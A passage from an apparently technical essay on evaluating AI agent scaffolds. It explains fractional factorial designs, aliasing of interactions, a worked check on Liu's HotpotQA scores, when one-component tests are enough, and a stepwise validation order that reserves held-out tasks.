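Building the variants is the harder part for scaffolds. Some combinations may not run, for example if one component calls another that has been removed. The averages also include scaffolds that nobody would deploy, like the 16 in Liu's study that had no way to submit an answer. A better design would keep the essential components on and vary only those whose value is in doubt.

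### Half of the 32 combinations

*The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) explains how to choose a useful part of a factorial design. For five components, developers write out all 16 combinations of the first four, using +1 for on and −1 for off, then set the fifth to the product of the other four. This selects the five scaffolds with one component, the ten with three, and the full scaffold. The other half contains the scaffolds with none, two or four.

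Sixteen scores aren't enough to estimate 32 separate quantities, so some effects share an estimate. According to the lecture notes *Fractional factorial designs*, this design pairs each main effect with a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction with the three-way interaction of the other three components. For instance, the estimate of the interaction between A and B also includes the interaction of C, D and E. If the three-way and larger interactions are negligible, the 16 scaffolds provide estimates of all five main effects and ten pairwise interactions.

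This design is also more precise than removing each component and each pair of components in turn, although both use 16 scaffolds. It estimates each pairwise interaction from all 16 scores instead of four, which halves the standard error. The two designs measure slightly different quantities, because this one averages each interaction over the settings of the other components, while removing pairs measures it with all the other components present.

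Box and Hunter expect large interactions among many factors to be rare when responses vary smoothly or when the alternatives are fairly similar. Scaffold components don't always meet those conditions. Suppose A, B and C are redundant checks, and using one or more of them raises the pass rate from 60% to 70%, while D and E do nothing. Even with exact measurements, the 16 scaffolds would show an interaction of +5 points between D and E, which comes entirely from the three-way interaction among the checks.

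Running the other half would expose the error, because the same interaction appears there as −5 points and the two estimates average to zero. Box and Hunter recommend this approach of using a second group of runs to resolve what the first left ambiguous. In one of their examples with four variables, the first eight runs gave a combined estimate of −1.6 for two pairwise interactions. Another eight runs made it possible to estimate them separately, at −0.4 and −1.2.

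Smaller fractions can screen many components. Box and Hunter note that 32 runs can screen 16 variables if at most three of them matter, because the design contains every combination of any three. The smallest fractions test 15 variables in 16 runs but mix main effects with pairwise interactions. A developer using one could easily mistake an interaction between two components for the effect of a third.

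#### A test with Liu's scores

Liu's 32 HotpotQA scores show what estimates we would have gotten by running only half of a real factorial experiment. The estimates here use the first-seed table, and each pairwise interaction is the difference between one component's effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent.

| Effect | All 32 scaffolds | Odd half | Even half |
|---|---|---|---|
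| Tool | +0.162 | +0.158 | +0.165 |
| Planning | −0.033 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Reasoning × reflection | +0.031 | +0.058 | +0.004 |

Either half alone would have been enough to identify the tool as the dominant component. The estimated interaction between reasoning and reflection differs between the halves, but its standard error in each half may be as large as 0.04, so the difference is weak evidence about three-way interactions. A fractional design tests fewer scaffolds, but it still requires enough runs to distinguish effects from noise.

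Testing all ten pairwise interactions also risks false alarms. At the 5% level, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no interactions exist.

### The case for one-component tests

Jarmak acknowledges that agent components interact, but argues that a series of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported attribution. This defense is reasonable, because many false claims about components can be refuted without testing for interactions. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, a plain agent beat an agent with a retrieval tool on both score and score per dollar. That comparison alone showed that the tool deserved no credit in that evaluation.

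One-component tests can also distinguish between explanations that a factorial design would not. Jarmak recommends comparing an agent's memory of written lessons with both no memory and the raw record of earlier attempts. If the raw record works as well as the written lessons, past experience helps but summarizing it adds nothing. A factorial experiment that only switched memory on and off could not reveal this, however many other components it included.

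In a 1973 paper, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel found one-at-a-time plans economical when random error is small compared with the expected main effects. He also warned that interactions between pairs of factors can bias the results, and showed how a few additional runs could separate main effects from interactions. Keeping each improvement before testing the next change can exploit some interactions, since each test uses the scaffold built so far. When noise is small, this method can achieve much of the possible improvement.

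Large main effects are common in scaffolds. Search dominated Liu's results, and compiler feedback added about 30 points to the Lean agent's score. Testing one component at a time would detect either effect with a modest number of runs. But most revisions to a mature scaffold change the score by a few points, and the noise is not small compared with effects of that size.

A leave-one-out test can also correctly show whether to delete a component from the current scaffold, even when components interact. Problems arise when developers act on several of these results at once, or keep relying on one after the scaffold has changed. A team can avoid most of these problems by making one change at a time, testing it with enough runs and occasionally retesting old components.

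### An order of use

The cheap tests are most useful as a way to decide where to spend runs on the expensive ones. A reasonable order is:

1. Run the current scaffold against itself. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this kind of null test, in which any difference must be noise. Then choose the smallest loss that would change the decision, and calculate the runs needed to detect it. Jarmak recommends giving no verdict if the budget can't cover them.
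2. Test each revision alone. Reject those that do clear harm, and check the records to make sure the component actually ran.
3. Test the approved revisions together against a fixed trusted version, pairing the results by task. This is the most important addition to component-wise validation, and it requires only two scaffolds.
4. If the bundle does worse than the separate results predict, by more than the noise, remove each revision from it in turn. Compare each loss with the gain measured in step 2. Also remove together any revisions that might do the same job.
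5. Run every combination of the two or three revisions that still look suspicious. For about five, use the 16-scaffold fraction, and add the other half if the results are hard to interpret.
6. Confirm the chosen scaffold on tasks that played no part in choosing it, and repeat step 3 when the model changes.

Developers have to reserve the tasks for the last step at the start. Jarmak points out that developers who repeatedly adjust a scaffold to the same tasks turn those tasks into training data, even though the model never changes. If they then use failures on the reserved tasks to guide further edits, they need a new reserved set for the next decision.
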